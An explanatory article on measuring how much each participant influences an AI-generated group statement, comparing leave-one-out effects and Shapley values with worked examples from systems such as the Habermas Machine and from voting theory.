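# Measuring how much each participant influenced an AI-written collective statement

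## How a language model turns many opinions into one statement

A collective statement is a text that a language model writes from several people's contributions, and that someone then presents as the group's view or a summary of its views. The group may be five strangers discussing the voting age or several thousand residents answering a public consultation. A contribution is anything a participant submits, such as an opinion, a critique, a vote or a ranking. Measuring a participant's influence means finding out how the text would have changed if their contribution had been absent or different.

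Attempts to summarize a group's views are much older than language models. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) traces them from the random-sample polls of the 1930s, which offered fixed answers to fixed questions, to online platforms such as Polis and Remesh, where participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Anyone can calculate how much one respondent influenced a poll. Removing one person from a sample of 1,000 changes each percentage by at most about a tenth of a point. Language models take in free text and produce free text, so this calculation can't show how much one participant influenced the resulting paragraph.

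Chance also affects what these models write. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next in a given text. To produce a sentence, the software draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Engineers call this sampling from the model. Two runs on the same opinions will therefore usually give different statements, and they may differ in more than wording.

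### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind built a system that writes such statements and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the system with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

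The participants never talk to each other. Each has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words (the average was 65). The software then gives the question and all the opinions to a 70-billion-parameter language model, which the researchers had trained further on group statements that earlier participants rated highly. It runs this generative model repeatedly until it has sixteen candidate group statements.

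A second, smaller model now guesses what each person would think of each candidate. Engineers call this kind of model a reward model: it returns a number instead of a text, and the number stands for how much somebody will like what the model received as input. The one in the Habermas Machine takes the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate statement. In a later paper on the same system, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, put its task as a question: would the person with opinion X like statement Y? The researchers trained it on rankings that real participants had given, broken up into pairs, using a standard formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If $r_i(s)$ is the score of statement $s$ for person $i$, the probability that $i$ prefers $s$ to another statement $t$ is

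$$P_i(s \succ t) = \frac{e^{r_i(s)}}{e^{r_i(s)} + e^{r_i(t)}}.$$

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. Sorting a participant's sixteen scores from high to low gives that participant's predicted ranking.

The software treats these predicted rankings as ballots of equal weight and holds an election among the candidates. It uses the Schulze method, a rule for ranked voting that compares the candidates two at a time. If the majorities form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), the rule compares the chains of victories that lead from one candidate to another, rating each chain by its weakest victory. Near-copies of a candidate cannot split its vote under this rule, which is useful when sixteen drafts come from one model and many of them are similar.

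No participant has voted yet. The software repeats the process to get several winning statements, usually four according to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong. The participants then rate and rank these, and the same voting rule picks one statement from their actual rankings. Everyone writes a critique of it, again in private. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to generate new candidates, then predicts new rankings and runs a new election. The participants rank the revised statements and finally say whether they prefer the winning revision or the statement they critiqued. Each question takes about fifteen minutes.

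Participants preferred the language model's statements to those written by nonprofessional human mediators from the same opinions 56 percent of the time. They also preferred the revised statement to the first one in roughly two thirds of the final comparisons, and revisions that used the critiques did better than those that didn't. But these figures measure a group's satisfaction, and a group can be satisfied with a statement to which one of its members contributed nothing.

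Some members will probably contribute little, because the statement is much shorter than the opinions combined. Five opinions of 65 words make 325 words, and the machine's statements averaged 126 in the comparison with human mediators, so more than half of the material would have to go even if the model added nothing of its own. But the model does add ideas. In a session on compulsory voting that *Habermas Machine* reproduces, the winning first statement proposed that the government invest in ways of raising turnout without coercion, a compromise that none of the five participants had suggested. Searching the opinions for the source of that proposal would turn up no match, although the participants' disagreement presumably helped prompt it. Four of them ended the session against fining people who do not vote. The fifth still dissented, and might reasonably ask how the statement had used his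 or her opinion.

### Where one person enters

No single step answers the dissenter's question, because each participant influences the outcome in several ways. The participant's opinion is an input to all sixteen drafts. The reward model also uses it to predict how the participant would rank those drafts, so a draft containing none of the participant's wording may still win because of that predicted ranking. Revel and Pénigaud point out that language models both write the statements and infer how each person would judge them. The participant then submits an actual ranking, writes a critique that again feeds into both the drafts and the predicted rankings, and submits a second actual ranking.

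A person can do well in one channel and badly in another. Suppose a participant argues that 16-year-olds pay tax and should therefore vote, and none of the sixteen drafts mentions tax. Even an accurate predicted ballot will not help, because every draft on it omits the argument. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 system had no special mechanism for making the drafts varied, beyond preventing the model from proposing identical text twice. They also describe the opposite failure, in which a reward model can misread people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their view into words. The predicted ballot of someone misread this way still has full weight, but it supports the wrong draft.

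When the researchers switched off parts of the system to see which contributed most to the high endorsement, the simulated election proved the most important. An audit that tracked only whose phrases appeared in the final text would therefore miss the component that did most to make the text acceptable. That component also depends on special training. The reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer general-purpose model that the researchers had only instructed to do the same job. A similar system built with an off-the-shelf chatbot may not predict ballots as well.

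A participant can also influence the final statement indirectly, through the other participants. If one person's opinion changes which statement wins the first election, the other four critique a different statement. Rerunning the models without that person cannot recover the critiques the other four would have written.

### One prompt for a whole consultation

A large consultation can use a much simpler procedure. Somebody gives all the responses to a general-purpose model with an instruction to summarise them, and publishes the output. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) studies 18 language models used in this way. The researchers collected 300 opinions from people in the United States on each of ten questions, and 1,000 on each of two questions to look more closely at minority views. They write the summary as $S = M(q, O)$, where $q$ is the question, $O$ the set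 of opinions and $M$ the model. The procedure has no predicted rankings, election or critiques, so participants can influence the summary only through the text of their own opinion, which is one of 300 or 1,000 in the input.

The researchers had each model summarise the same input three times to capture sampling variation. They also trained a separate model on human ratings to score how well a summary reflected each single opinion, informed the reader, stayed balanced and suited policymakers. The average score improved as the number of opinions grew from ten to about a hundred and then levelled off. Summaries scored lower on reflecting the opinions of people who believed that they differed from most of the country than on reflecting those of other participants. The gap was up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 for a question about how AI had changed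 people's lives. These scores measure representation, which is how well a text expresses somebody's view, whatever the cause. They do not measure whether the summary would have been different if that person had not taken part.

That second question is in one respect easier to answer for the one-prompt summary. To find out what happens without a given participant, one can delete their paragraph from the input and run the model again, with no later human reactions to reconstruct. But one opinion in a thousand is unlikely to change the text much. The Habermas Machine's tests used groups of at most five. Its designers think newer models could take in a thousand opinions at once, but Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that it is already hard to check a statement made from that many, for instance to make sure it does not rest on opinions nobody gave.

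### Notation

For both kinds of system, let $N$ be the set of all participants and $f$ the complete procedure, including the instructions, the models, any voting rule, and every other step between the contributions and the published text. Then $f(N)$ is the statement made from everybody's contributions, and $f(N \text{ without } i)$ is the statement the same procedure makes when only person $i$'s contribution is missing. In the Habermas Machine, an experimenter could delete a participant's opinion from the generative model's input but keep the predicted ballot, or do the reverse. Here, "missing" means that everything $i$ supplied is removed.

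Generating the second statement is the idea behind what *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) calls knockout regeneration. This method removes a contribution that may have shaped a clause, generates the clause again, and checks what changes. Because the models sample, $f(N)$ and $f(N \text{ without } i)$ are each one of many statements a model could have generated from the same opinions. The two may therefore differ even when $i$ made no difference.

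Measuring influence also requires a way to measure how far apart two texts are. Many methods begin with an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding model that Tessler and colleagues used produces 768 numbers for each opinion or statement. A program can compare two lists much as it would compare two positions on a map. From such comparisons, Tessler and colleagues estimated that revised statements gave minority opinions somewhat more weight than the minority's share of the group.

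### Ignored, underweighted or misstated

A participant who is unhappy with a collective statement may have any of three complaints, and evidence that settles one can be irrelevant to another.

A participant who says "my view was ignored" is making a claim about cause: that $f(N)$ is no different, apart from chance, from what $f(N \text{ without } i)$ would have been. The direct way to test this is to generate statements with and without the contribution, several times each. Reading the published text is a poor substitute, because if two other people made the same point, it may well appear in the statement even though the third person's opinion changed nothing. Zaghouani proposes an "erasure" score that uses only the text. For every critique marked as important, it measures the similarity between the critique and the closest clause of the statement, and counts the shortfall as a penalty. A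 high score is a good sign that a view is missing from the statement, but it doesn't show whether the critique affected the drafting.

A participant who says "my view got too little weight" accepts that the view had some effect but disputes its size. Supporting that complaint requires a measure of the participant's influence, comparable measures for the others, and a standard for how much influence would have been enough. No measurement supplies that standard. For example, users of Zaghouani's "coverage" score, which records how closely a statement matches each cluster of similar opinions, may weight all clusters equally or in proportion to their size. With 90 people in one cluster and 10 in another, the smaller cluster counts for half of the score under equal weighting and a tenth under proportional weighting, so a complaint that succeeds under one may fail under the other. The Habermas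 Machine does set a standard for its election by giving each participant one equal ballot, but equal ballots do not guarantee equal influence on the drafts.

Checking the complaint "My view was misstated" requires comparing what the person wrote with what the statement attributes to them or to people who think like them. Zaghouani would let participants flag any clause that misrepresents their contribution, with a basic allowance of three challenges per person in each round. Regenerating the statement without the person's opinion helps little here and can mislead. Suppose someone writes that 16-year-olds should vote in local elections only, and the statement reports that some participants want the voting age lowered to 16. If that sentence disappears when the system is run again without their opinion, the participant had influence, but the complaint is still justified because the statement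 left out the limit to local elections.

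## Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values: the formulas and what they assume

Two formulas in common use put a number on each participant's influence, and they can disagree completely about the same person.

Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values both require a value function, which scores the statement produced from any subset of the participants. For a subset $S$, the system writes a statement $f(S)$ from the contributions of the people in $S$ alone, and $v(S)$ is the score of that statement. The score might be the number of topics the statement mentions, or its similarity to the published statement. Since the system can write different statements from the same contributions, $v(S)$ should be an average over many runs.

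The score can also be based on a probability instead of a list of topics. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to divide royalties among the owners of a model's training data. Its $v(S)$ is the logarithm of the probability that a model trained only on the data of the owners in $S$ would generate the same picture or text as the real model. For a consultation, $v(S)$ could similarly measure how probable the published statement is when the model is given only the opinions in $S$.

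### The two formulas

The leave-one-out effect of person $i$ is the full score minus the score without that person:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Here $N \setminus \{i\}$ means everyone except $i$. A negative effect means that the statement would have scored higher without them.

The Shapley value takes more explaining. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns together among its members. Imagine that the participants arrive one at a time and that the system writes a new statement after each arrival. Each person gets credit for the change in score when they arrive. That change depends on who came earlier, so one works it out for every possible order of arrival and takes the average. With $n$ participants there are $n!$ orders (6 for three people, 120 for five), and

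$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i(\pi)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over the orders and $P_i(\pi)$ is the set of people who arrive before $i$. Many orders put the same people ahead of $i$, so one can also sum over subsets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the people in $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange those people and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange the people who come after $i$.

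The leave-one-out effect is the term of this sum in which $i$ arrives last. Its weight is $1/n$, which is a fifth in a group of five and a thousandth in a consultation with 1,000 participants. The other terms come from statements for smaller groups, which nobody published. Thirty people form about a billion subsets, so for large groups researchers can only estimate the Shapley value.

### What the axioms mean for participants

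Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. *Efficiency* requires the participants' values to add up to the score of the full statement, minus the score of a statement written from no contributions if that isn't zero. *Symmetry* gives two participants the same value if adding either of them to any group of the others would change the score by the same amount. The *null player* condition gives zero to a participant whose contribution never changes the score, whoever else is included. Under *linearity*, if a score is the sum of several parts, a participant's value for the total is the sum of their values for the parts, so an analyst can calculate values for "mentions cycle lanes" and "mentions parking" separately and add them.

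These conditions suit the sharing of money. If someone adds nothing to a firm's profit under any circumstances, it seems fair to pay them nothing. But in a consultation, a participant whose opinion never changes the statement (a null player) may have a grievance, because the model may have failed to process what they wrote. The formula gives them the same zero as a participant who submitted a blank form.

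The leave-one-out effect also satisfies symmetry, linearity and the null player condition, and fails only efficiency. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) reaches a similar result for measuring how much each feature of an investment strategy contributed to its return. Under its slightly different list of requirements, the only fault of leaving out one feature at a time is that the parts may not add up to the whole. A firm that pays bonuses out of a fixed sum needs them to add up. A participant who says "my view was ignored" probably doesn't, because that complaint is about one person's effect, whatever the total. A complaint about weight does need a total, because weight is a share of it.

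Shapley values can mislead when converted to percentages, because the percentages add up to 100 whether the total being divided is large or tiny. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues had an image model draw logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, then calculated percentages for four data owners. The owners were other brands, and none had supplied such logos. Their percentages came out nearly equal, although none of their data had much to do with the result. An organiser who reports each participant's percentage of the influence should therefore report the underlying total as well.

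### Cycle lanes and parking

Suppose three people answer a consultation about a street. A and B ask for cycle lanes, and C asks for parking. The system mentions a theme if anyone raises it, and $v$ counts the themes in the statement. The full statement mentions both themes and scores 2. A statement from A and B alone scores 1, and so does a statement from any one person. With three people, one can write out all six orders:

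| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Whichever of A and B comes first adds cycle lanes to the statement, and the other adds nothing. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. C always adds parking, so C's value is 1. The three values sum to 2, the score of the full statement.

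The leave-one-out effects sum to only 1. If either A or B withdraws, the other's request keeps cycle lanes in the statement, so neither gets credit for a theme that would disappear if both withdrew. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) describes the same kind of case for the internal parts of a language model, where two parts do the same essential job and one would be enough, so leave-one-out scores both at zero.

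This zero correctly answers a narrow question, though many authors treat it as an error. It means that the statement would have been the same without A's contribution, given that B also contributed. A can't conclude from it that the system ignored requests for cycle lanes. The Shapley value of 1/2 better indicates whether it did.

### When many people agree

Suppose instead that 99 people ask for cycle lanes, while C still asks for parking. A cyclist adds the cycle-lane theme only by arriving before the other 98, which happens in 1 of every 99 orders. Each cyclist's Shapley value is therefore 1/99, or about 0.01, and C's is still 1. On this measure C has 99 times as much influence as any cyclist, although the statement mentions both themes.

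The general rule comes from research on training data. Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, consider a set of examples that falls into clusters, where a cluster contributes a fixed amount $u_k$ as soon as at least one of its $n_k$ members is present. They prove that each member's Shapley value is then

$$\phi_i = \frac{u_k}{n_k}.$$

Leave-one-out gives every member of a cluster of identical opinions a score of zero, unless the cluster has only one member. A real consultation would follow this rule only roughly, because real opinions are rarely exact duplicates. For example, two people who both want cycle lanes may give different reasons. The rule should hold more closely when the opinions overlap more.

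A low Shapley value can thus mean either that many people agreed with the participant or that their input had no effect on the statement. Suppose another participant asks for benches and the system never mentions them, whoever else takes part. That person's value is 0, compared with 0.01 for a cyclist. Because the model's output varies by chance, a difference of one hundredth of a theme would be very hard to detect, and Wang and colleagues warn that values for very small sources of data are likely to be noisy. In a large consultation, a value near zero is therefore very weak evidence that the system ignored a participant.

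The cyclists' low values also follow from the choice of $v$. Counting themes treats each theme as equally important, however many people raised it. Suppose $v$ instead counts the participants whose theme the statement mentions, so that cycle lanes are worth 99 and parking 1. Then $u_k = n_k$, and everyone's Shapley value is 1. Brajovic and colleagues derive this equality for any set of clusters whose worth is proportional to their size. For the same statement and contributions, C is 99 times as influential as a cyclist under the first $v$ and equally influential under the second.

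That decision is about fairness, as was the choice between equal and proportional weights for Zaghouani's clusters of opinions, but here it affects individuals. If the system leaves out parking, the score falls from 2 to 1 when $v$ counts themes. When $v$ counts people, it falls only from 100 to 99, and an organiser who looked only at the total might not notice. Someone who thinks a summary should cover the range of views will prefer to count themes, while someone who thinks it should reflect how many people hold each view will prefer to count people. The Shapley axioms can't settle this, because they apply only after somebody has chosen $v$. Counting people doesn't fix the leave-one-out effect either. If one cyclist is removed, 98 others remain, the statement still mentions cycle lanes, and that cyclist's effect is still zero.

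Shapley values also depend on who counts as one participant. If A sends in the same request under two names in the three-person example, there are three requests for cycle lanes, and A's two identities together get 2/3 while B's value falls to 1/3. If 98 of the 99 cyclists sign a joint letter that counts as one contribution, the remaining cyclist's value rises from 1/99 to 1/2. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a copyright owner could gain under their own scheme by copying, splitting or merging data. An organiser who wants to publish Shapley values would have to set the rules for joint letters and repeat submissions in advance.

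Using a different average would change the numbers again. The Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory, gives every subset of the other participants the same weight. In the model that Brajovic and colleagues use, each member of a cluster then gets $u_k/2^{n_k-1}$. In the small example, A and B each get 1/2, the same as their Shapley value, but each of the 99 cyclists gets $1/2^{98}$, which is effectively zero.

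These differences would matter if an organiser used the values to decide whose contributions to keep. Suppose the input is too long for the model, so the organiser deletes the contributions with the lowest Shapley values. On the theme count, the cyclists' contributions have the lowest values, so the organiser could delete all 99 before deleting the request for parking. Brajovic and colleagues describe this failure for training data, where deleting the lowest-valued examples removes large clusters too early and accuracy drops sharply once a cluster's last member is gone.

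### A case in which contributions simply add up

The two measures agree whenever each participant adds a fixed amount to the score, whoever else takes part. In symbols,

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} a_i,$$

where $b$ is the score with no contributions and $a_i$ is the amount that person $i$ adds. Then $v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S) = a_i$ for every $S$. The last arrival adds $a_i$, the average over all arrivals is $a_i$, and there is nothing to argue about.

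Some mathematical models of how people influence one another have this form. Papachristou and Kleinberg (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Consensus Disparity in Social and Information Networks*, use one that Friedkin and Johnsen proposed in 1990. Each person $i$ has a private opinion, a number $s_i$ that never changes, and an expressed opinion $x_i$ that does. At each step everyone replaces their expressed opinion with a weighted average of their own private opinion and the opinions their neighbours currently express:

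$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{s_i + \sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,x_j(t)}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between $i$ and $j$. The expressed opinions settle at $z = (I+L)^{-1}s$. Here $s$ is the list of private opinions, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $L$ is a matrix that depends only on the links. Each final opinion is therefore a weighted sum of the private opinions, with weights that the network fixes in advance.

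Dana and Eli are neighbours with a link of strength 1. Dana privately wants the council to remove 6 parking spaces, and Eli wants it to remove 3. Each keeps moving to the midpoint between their own private figure and the figure the other last expressed, until Dana ends at 5 and Eli at 4. Dana's final figure, $v$, is two thirds of 6 plus one third of 3, so Dana's opinion contributes 4 and Eli's contributes 1. If we set Eli's private opinion to zero, Dana ends at 4 instead of 5, so Eli's leave-one-out effect is 1. If we instead start with both opinions at zero and restore them one at a time, Eli's adds 1 whether it is restored before or after Dana's, so Eli's Shapley value is also 1.

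Papachristou and Kleinberg split the outcome in this way between two groups, and the same algebra splits it between individuals. But it works only if a person without an opinion stays in the network and continues to pass on what others say. If Eli is deleted instead, Dana has nobody to listen to and stays at 6, so Eli's effect is 5 minus 6, or −1, instead of +1. Papachristou and Kleinberg reject deletion because the parts would no longer sum to the outcome. Even in the easy case, then, a person's measured effect depends on what replaces them. Deleting a participant's paragraph from a prompt looks more like removing Eli than like setting his opinion to zero.

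### Why generated text does not add up

Overlap is one reason, as the cyclists show. Another is that some passages need several people. The Habermas Machine's compromise on compulsory voting presumably depended on opinions from both sides. Suppose two people, one from each side, were enough to produce such a compromise, and neither would have produced it alone. Let $v$ be 1 if the statement contains the compromise and 0 if it doesn't. Removing either person removes the compromise, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 1, and the effects sum to 2 for a single proposal. The Shapley values are 1/2 each. Leave-one-out therefore gives too little credit in total when contributions duplicate one another and too much when they depend on one another.

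An election among drafts is not additive either. If four of five participants prefer the winning draft to its only rival, removing any one participant would not change the winner, so nobody has a leave-one-out effect on the result. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky similarly point out that when a score can only be 0 or 1, leaving out one element at a time can only show that element to be decisive or irrelevant.

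When contributions compete for space, the Shapley value can be more misleading than the leave-one-out effect. Suppose one person asks for cycle lanes, another for parking and a third for benches. The statement has room for two themes and the system puts benches last, so the published statement mentions only cycle lanes and parking. Suppose also that a statement scores 1 if it mentions benches and 0 if it doesn't. The published statement scores 0 and would still score 0 without the third person, so their leave-one-out effect is 0, which fits a complaint of having been ignored. Their Shapley value is 2/3. The system would have mentioned benches for any smaller group that included them, so they add the theme when they arrive first or second, but not when they arrive last. The other two get −1/3 each for crowding benches out. The values sum to zero, as efficiency requires, but the third person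 gets a large positive value because of statements the system would have written for smaller groups, even though their complaint is about the published statement, which leaves out their request.

### How far the measures agree on language-model outputs

An experiment on prompt wording gives evidence on how often the two measures diverge in practice. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2026) asked four language models 48 simple questions, sixteen each about flights, hotels and smartphones. Each question offered two options, A and B, such as a flight that costs \$200 and takes five hours and one that costs \$350 and takes two, and the models had to answer A or B. The score was the log-odds of answering A, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of A to the probability of B. Mohammadi read these probabilities directly from the models, so chance did not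 affect the results.

The "participants" in this experiment were pieces of the prompt. In one version they were ten or eleven small edits, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon, and Mohammadi tested every combination of them. In the other they were the question's 40 to 49 separate words, prices, durations and line breaks. Mohammadi replaced each missing word with an underscore and estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

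The effects were not additive. Raising the price of flight A by \$150 lowered one model's log-odds by 3.25 with the original wording but by only 2.50 after all ten edits. Mohammadi then ranked the pieces of each question by Shapley value and by leave-one-out effect and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The median correlation for each model and type of question was between 0.61 and 0.87 for the edits and between 0.46 and 0.62 for the words. One model's scores were too coarse to show the direction of most effects. For the other three, the two measures agreed on whether a word pushed the answer towards A or B for about 66 to 78 percent of words, compared with about half for guessing.

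Some of the disagreements were large. For one model, the \$350 price of flight B had a Shapley value of only −0.03, but removing it from the complete question lowered the log-odds of A by 1.50. A price has little effect when much of the question is replaced by underscores and a large effect when the rest is intact, and the Shapley value averages over both cases. Moehle and colleagues found the opposite in a simulated investment strategy with seven features, where leaving out one feature at a time mostly gave too little credit because the other six made up for the loss. So no general correction would turn one measure into the other.

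It is uncertain how much of this carries over to collective statements. Removing one participant's opinion leaves a complete and readable set of opinions, much as every combination of edits leaves a complete question, so the higher correlations may be the better guide. But participants often repeat one another, and a statement is a whole paragraph rather than one letter. Work by Ye and Yoganarasimhan, which Mohammadi mentions, is closer to a consultation because it divides a summary's value among its source documents.

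Mohammadi proposes reporting three numbers for every piece: the Shapley value, the leave-one-out effect, and the effect of adding the piece alone, $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$. The third number would help with consultations as well, and it requires only one more statement per participant, plus one written from no contributions. For each of the 99 cyclists, scored on the theme they raised, the effect alone is 1 and the leave-one-out effect is 0. The person who asked for benches in a statement with room for two themes has the same two numbers. The difference is visible in the published text, which includes cycle lanes, because other people asked for them too, but not benches.

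## Influencing a statement and being represented by it

A statement can match a participant's view exactly even if the system would have written the same statement without them. A participant can also change the statement a lot and still find that it is far from their view.

Suppose a council has a surplus of ten million pounds and asks five residents how many millions, from 0 to 10, should go to libraries. They answer 2, 2, 5, 8 and 8, and the system publishes the mean, which is 5. To find one person's leave-one-out effect, let $x_i$ be that person's figure and $m$ the mean of all $n$ figures. The figures add up to $nm$. Without person $i$ they add up to $nm - x_i$, and dividing by the remaining $n-1$ people gives

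$$m_{-i} = \frac{nm - x_i}{n-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m - m_{-i} = \frac{x_i - m}{n-1}.$$

| Answer | Mean without this person | Effect on the mean | Distance from the published 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.75 | −0.75 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4.25 | +0.75 | 3 |

The person who asked for 5 million gets exactly that figure and has no effect on the result. The other four each move the result by 0.75 million, and each ends up three million away from it. The same pattern holds for any set of figures when a system takes a mean, because the numerator of the fraction is the gap between a person's figure and the published one. Ranking participants from most to least influential therefore also ranks them from worst to best represented. An organiser who read large leave-one-out effects as a sign that the consultation had treated people well would be drawing the opposite of the correct conclusion.

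The mean does not favour anyone, either. Each person moves it one fifth of the way from the average of the other four towards their own figure. Without the person at 2, the mean would be 5.75, so that person lowers it by a fifth of the 3.75 difference, or 0.75. The person at 5 has the same weight but does not move the mean, because the other four already average 5.

Unlike a mean, a generated text can report several positions at once. Suppose the statement instead reads "Participants proposed 2, 5 or 8 million." All five participants can now find their own figure in it. Removing one of the people at 2 changes nothing, because the other one remains, as with the residents who all wanted cycle lanes. Removing the person at 5 deletes that figure, so that person is now the only one with a leave-one-out effect, although nobody's answer has changed.

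### Four combinations and the complaints they support

A participant falls into one of four cases, depending on whether their contribution changed the statement and whether the statement expresses their view.

| | The statement expresses their view | The statement does not express it |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing the contribution changes the statement** | The only person to ask for parking, when the statement mentions parking. Little to complain about. | The people at 2 and 8, when the system publishes the mean. "Ignored" is false, but "too little weight" or "misstated" may be true. |
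| **Removing it changes nothing** | The person at 5, when the system publishes the mean. "Ignored" is true as a claim about cause, but the text says what they wanted. | Someone whose request for benches never appears. "Ignored" has its best support here. |

The people at 2 and 8 can't say the system ignored them. Whether they got too little weight depends on the standard used, though a fifth each seems hard to fault. Whether the statement misstates anyone's view depends on its wording. "The group agreed on five million" attributes to four people a figure none of them gave, whereas "the average answer was five million" misstates nobody's view.

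Even a result in the bottom right cell does not prove neglect, because a participant who was outvoted can look the same on both measures as one whose answer the system never read. Suppose the answers are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9 million, and the system publishes the median, the middle answer when they are put in order. The median is 2 million with or without the person who answered 9 million, so that person has no effect on the result and is 7 million away from it. But the system used their answer in the same way as the other four.

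### When taking part makes things worse

A contribution can also push the statement away from its author's view. To detect this, one has to compare both statements with what the person wanted, and not only with each other. For numerical opinions, a person's gain from taking part is

$$g_i = |x_i - f(N \setminus \{i\})| - |x_i - f(N)|,$$

which is how far the result would have been from their view without them, minus how far it is with them. When the system takes a mean, the gain is never negative. It is 0.75 for each of the people at 2 and 8, who would have been 3.75 away and are 3 away.

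Other rules give no such guarantee. Suppose the system averages the answers if they lie within four points of one another, and otherwise reports the most common answer. Four people answer 4, 4, 4 and 8, so the system reports the mean, 5. A fifth person answers 10. The answers now span six points, so the system reports 4. The fifth person wanted more money for libraries, but their answer lowered the reported amount by a million pounds. The result was 5 points from their answer without them and is 6 points from it with them, so their gain is 5 minus 6, or −1.

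No published system is reported to use this rule, but a summary could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a model leaves out any topic that fewer than five people mention. Four residents want to close a street to cars, and a fifth writes in to object. The objection brings the topic up to the threshold, so the summary now includes the closure, which it would otherwise have left out, and reports that most people who mentioned it support it.

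Here the person would have been better off if their view had been given zero weight, so the complaint "my view was ignored" is wrong and "my view got too little weight" is too mild. An audit that measures only how far apart the two statements are would count this harm as influence.

### Lucky, powerful or successful

The political theorist Brian Barry would have called the resident at 5 lucky. His 1980 article "Is it Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" distinguishes luck from power, and Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote his definitions in *Power and Luck*. Luck is "the probability of getting what you want without trying", and decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you do try. Power depends on how much opposition a person could overcome. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more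 powerful.

On this account, someone whose view prevailed without their help may still have power. The resident who answered 5 made no difference this time, but if the other four had all answered 10, that resident's answer would have lowered the mean from 10 to 9.

The political scientist Keith Dowding called capitalists "systematically lucky" because governments tend to do what suits them without being asked. Lukes and Haglund doubt that "luck" is the right word. They reply that capitalists constrain governments simply by carrying on their business, and that a lasting match between some people's interests and the outcome needs an explanation other than chance. If one kind of participant finds their view in every collective statement, it is likewise reasonable to suspect something other than chance. The Habermas Machine's designers trained its drafting model on statements that earlier participants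 had rated highly, so the model may already be biased towards those people's tastes when a new group starts writing. A leave-one-out test cannot reveal this bias, because the same model writes the statements with and without the participant.

Voting theorists have turned Barry's distinction into formulas. Laruelle, Martínez and Valenciano (2006), in *Success Versus Decisiveness*, argue that success, meaning that the result is the one a person voted for, matters more than decisiveness when one judges whether a voting rule is a good one. The definitions appear in a draft of the article, *Success versus decisiveness* (2004). Let $S$ be the set of people who vote yes, $W$ the collection of all sets large enough to pass a proposal, and $p(S)$ the probability of each pattern of votes. Person $i$'s probability of success is

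$$\Omega_i = \sum_{S:\, i \in S \in W} p(S) \;+ \sum_{S:\, i \notin S \notin W} p(S).$$

The first sum covers the cases in which $i$ votes yes and the proposal passes, and the second those in which $i$ votes no and it fails. The probability of being decisive, $\Phi_i$, counts only the cases among these in which the result would have changed if $i$ had voted the other way. The remainder is Barry's luck, $\Lambda_i$, so that

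$$\Omega_i = \Phi_i + \Lambda_i.$$

When five people vote by simple majority and every pattern of votes is equally probable, each person succeeds with probability 11/16, of which 6/16 comes from being decisive and 5/16 from luck. Almost half of a voter's successes would therefore have happened anyway. With 1,001 voters, the probability of being decisive drops to about 2.5 percent, but the probability of success is still about 51 percent. In a large consultation, most people whose view appears in the result will therefore not have caused it to appear.

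When every pattern is equally probable, success can be calculated from decisiveness, since $2\Omega_i = 1 + \Phi_i$. Laruelle and colleagues say this equation led a generation of theorists to believe that the two were the same thing on different scales. They prove that the equation fails for at least one voting rule whenever the patterns are not equally probable. In practice, the patterns never are equally probable. For example, if five people always agree, each succeeds every time and none is ever decisive. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, therefore require both the voting rule and the voters' behaviour to measure either quantity. An organiser who knows only how a system combines contributions can't tell how often it will satisfy anyone.

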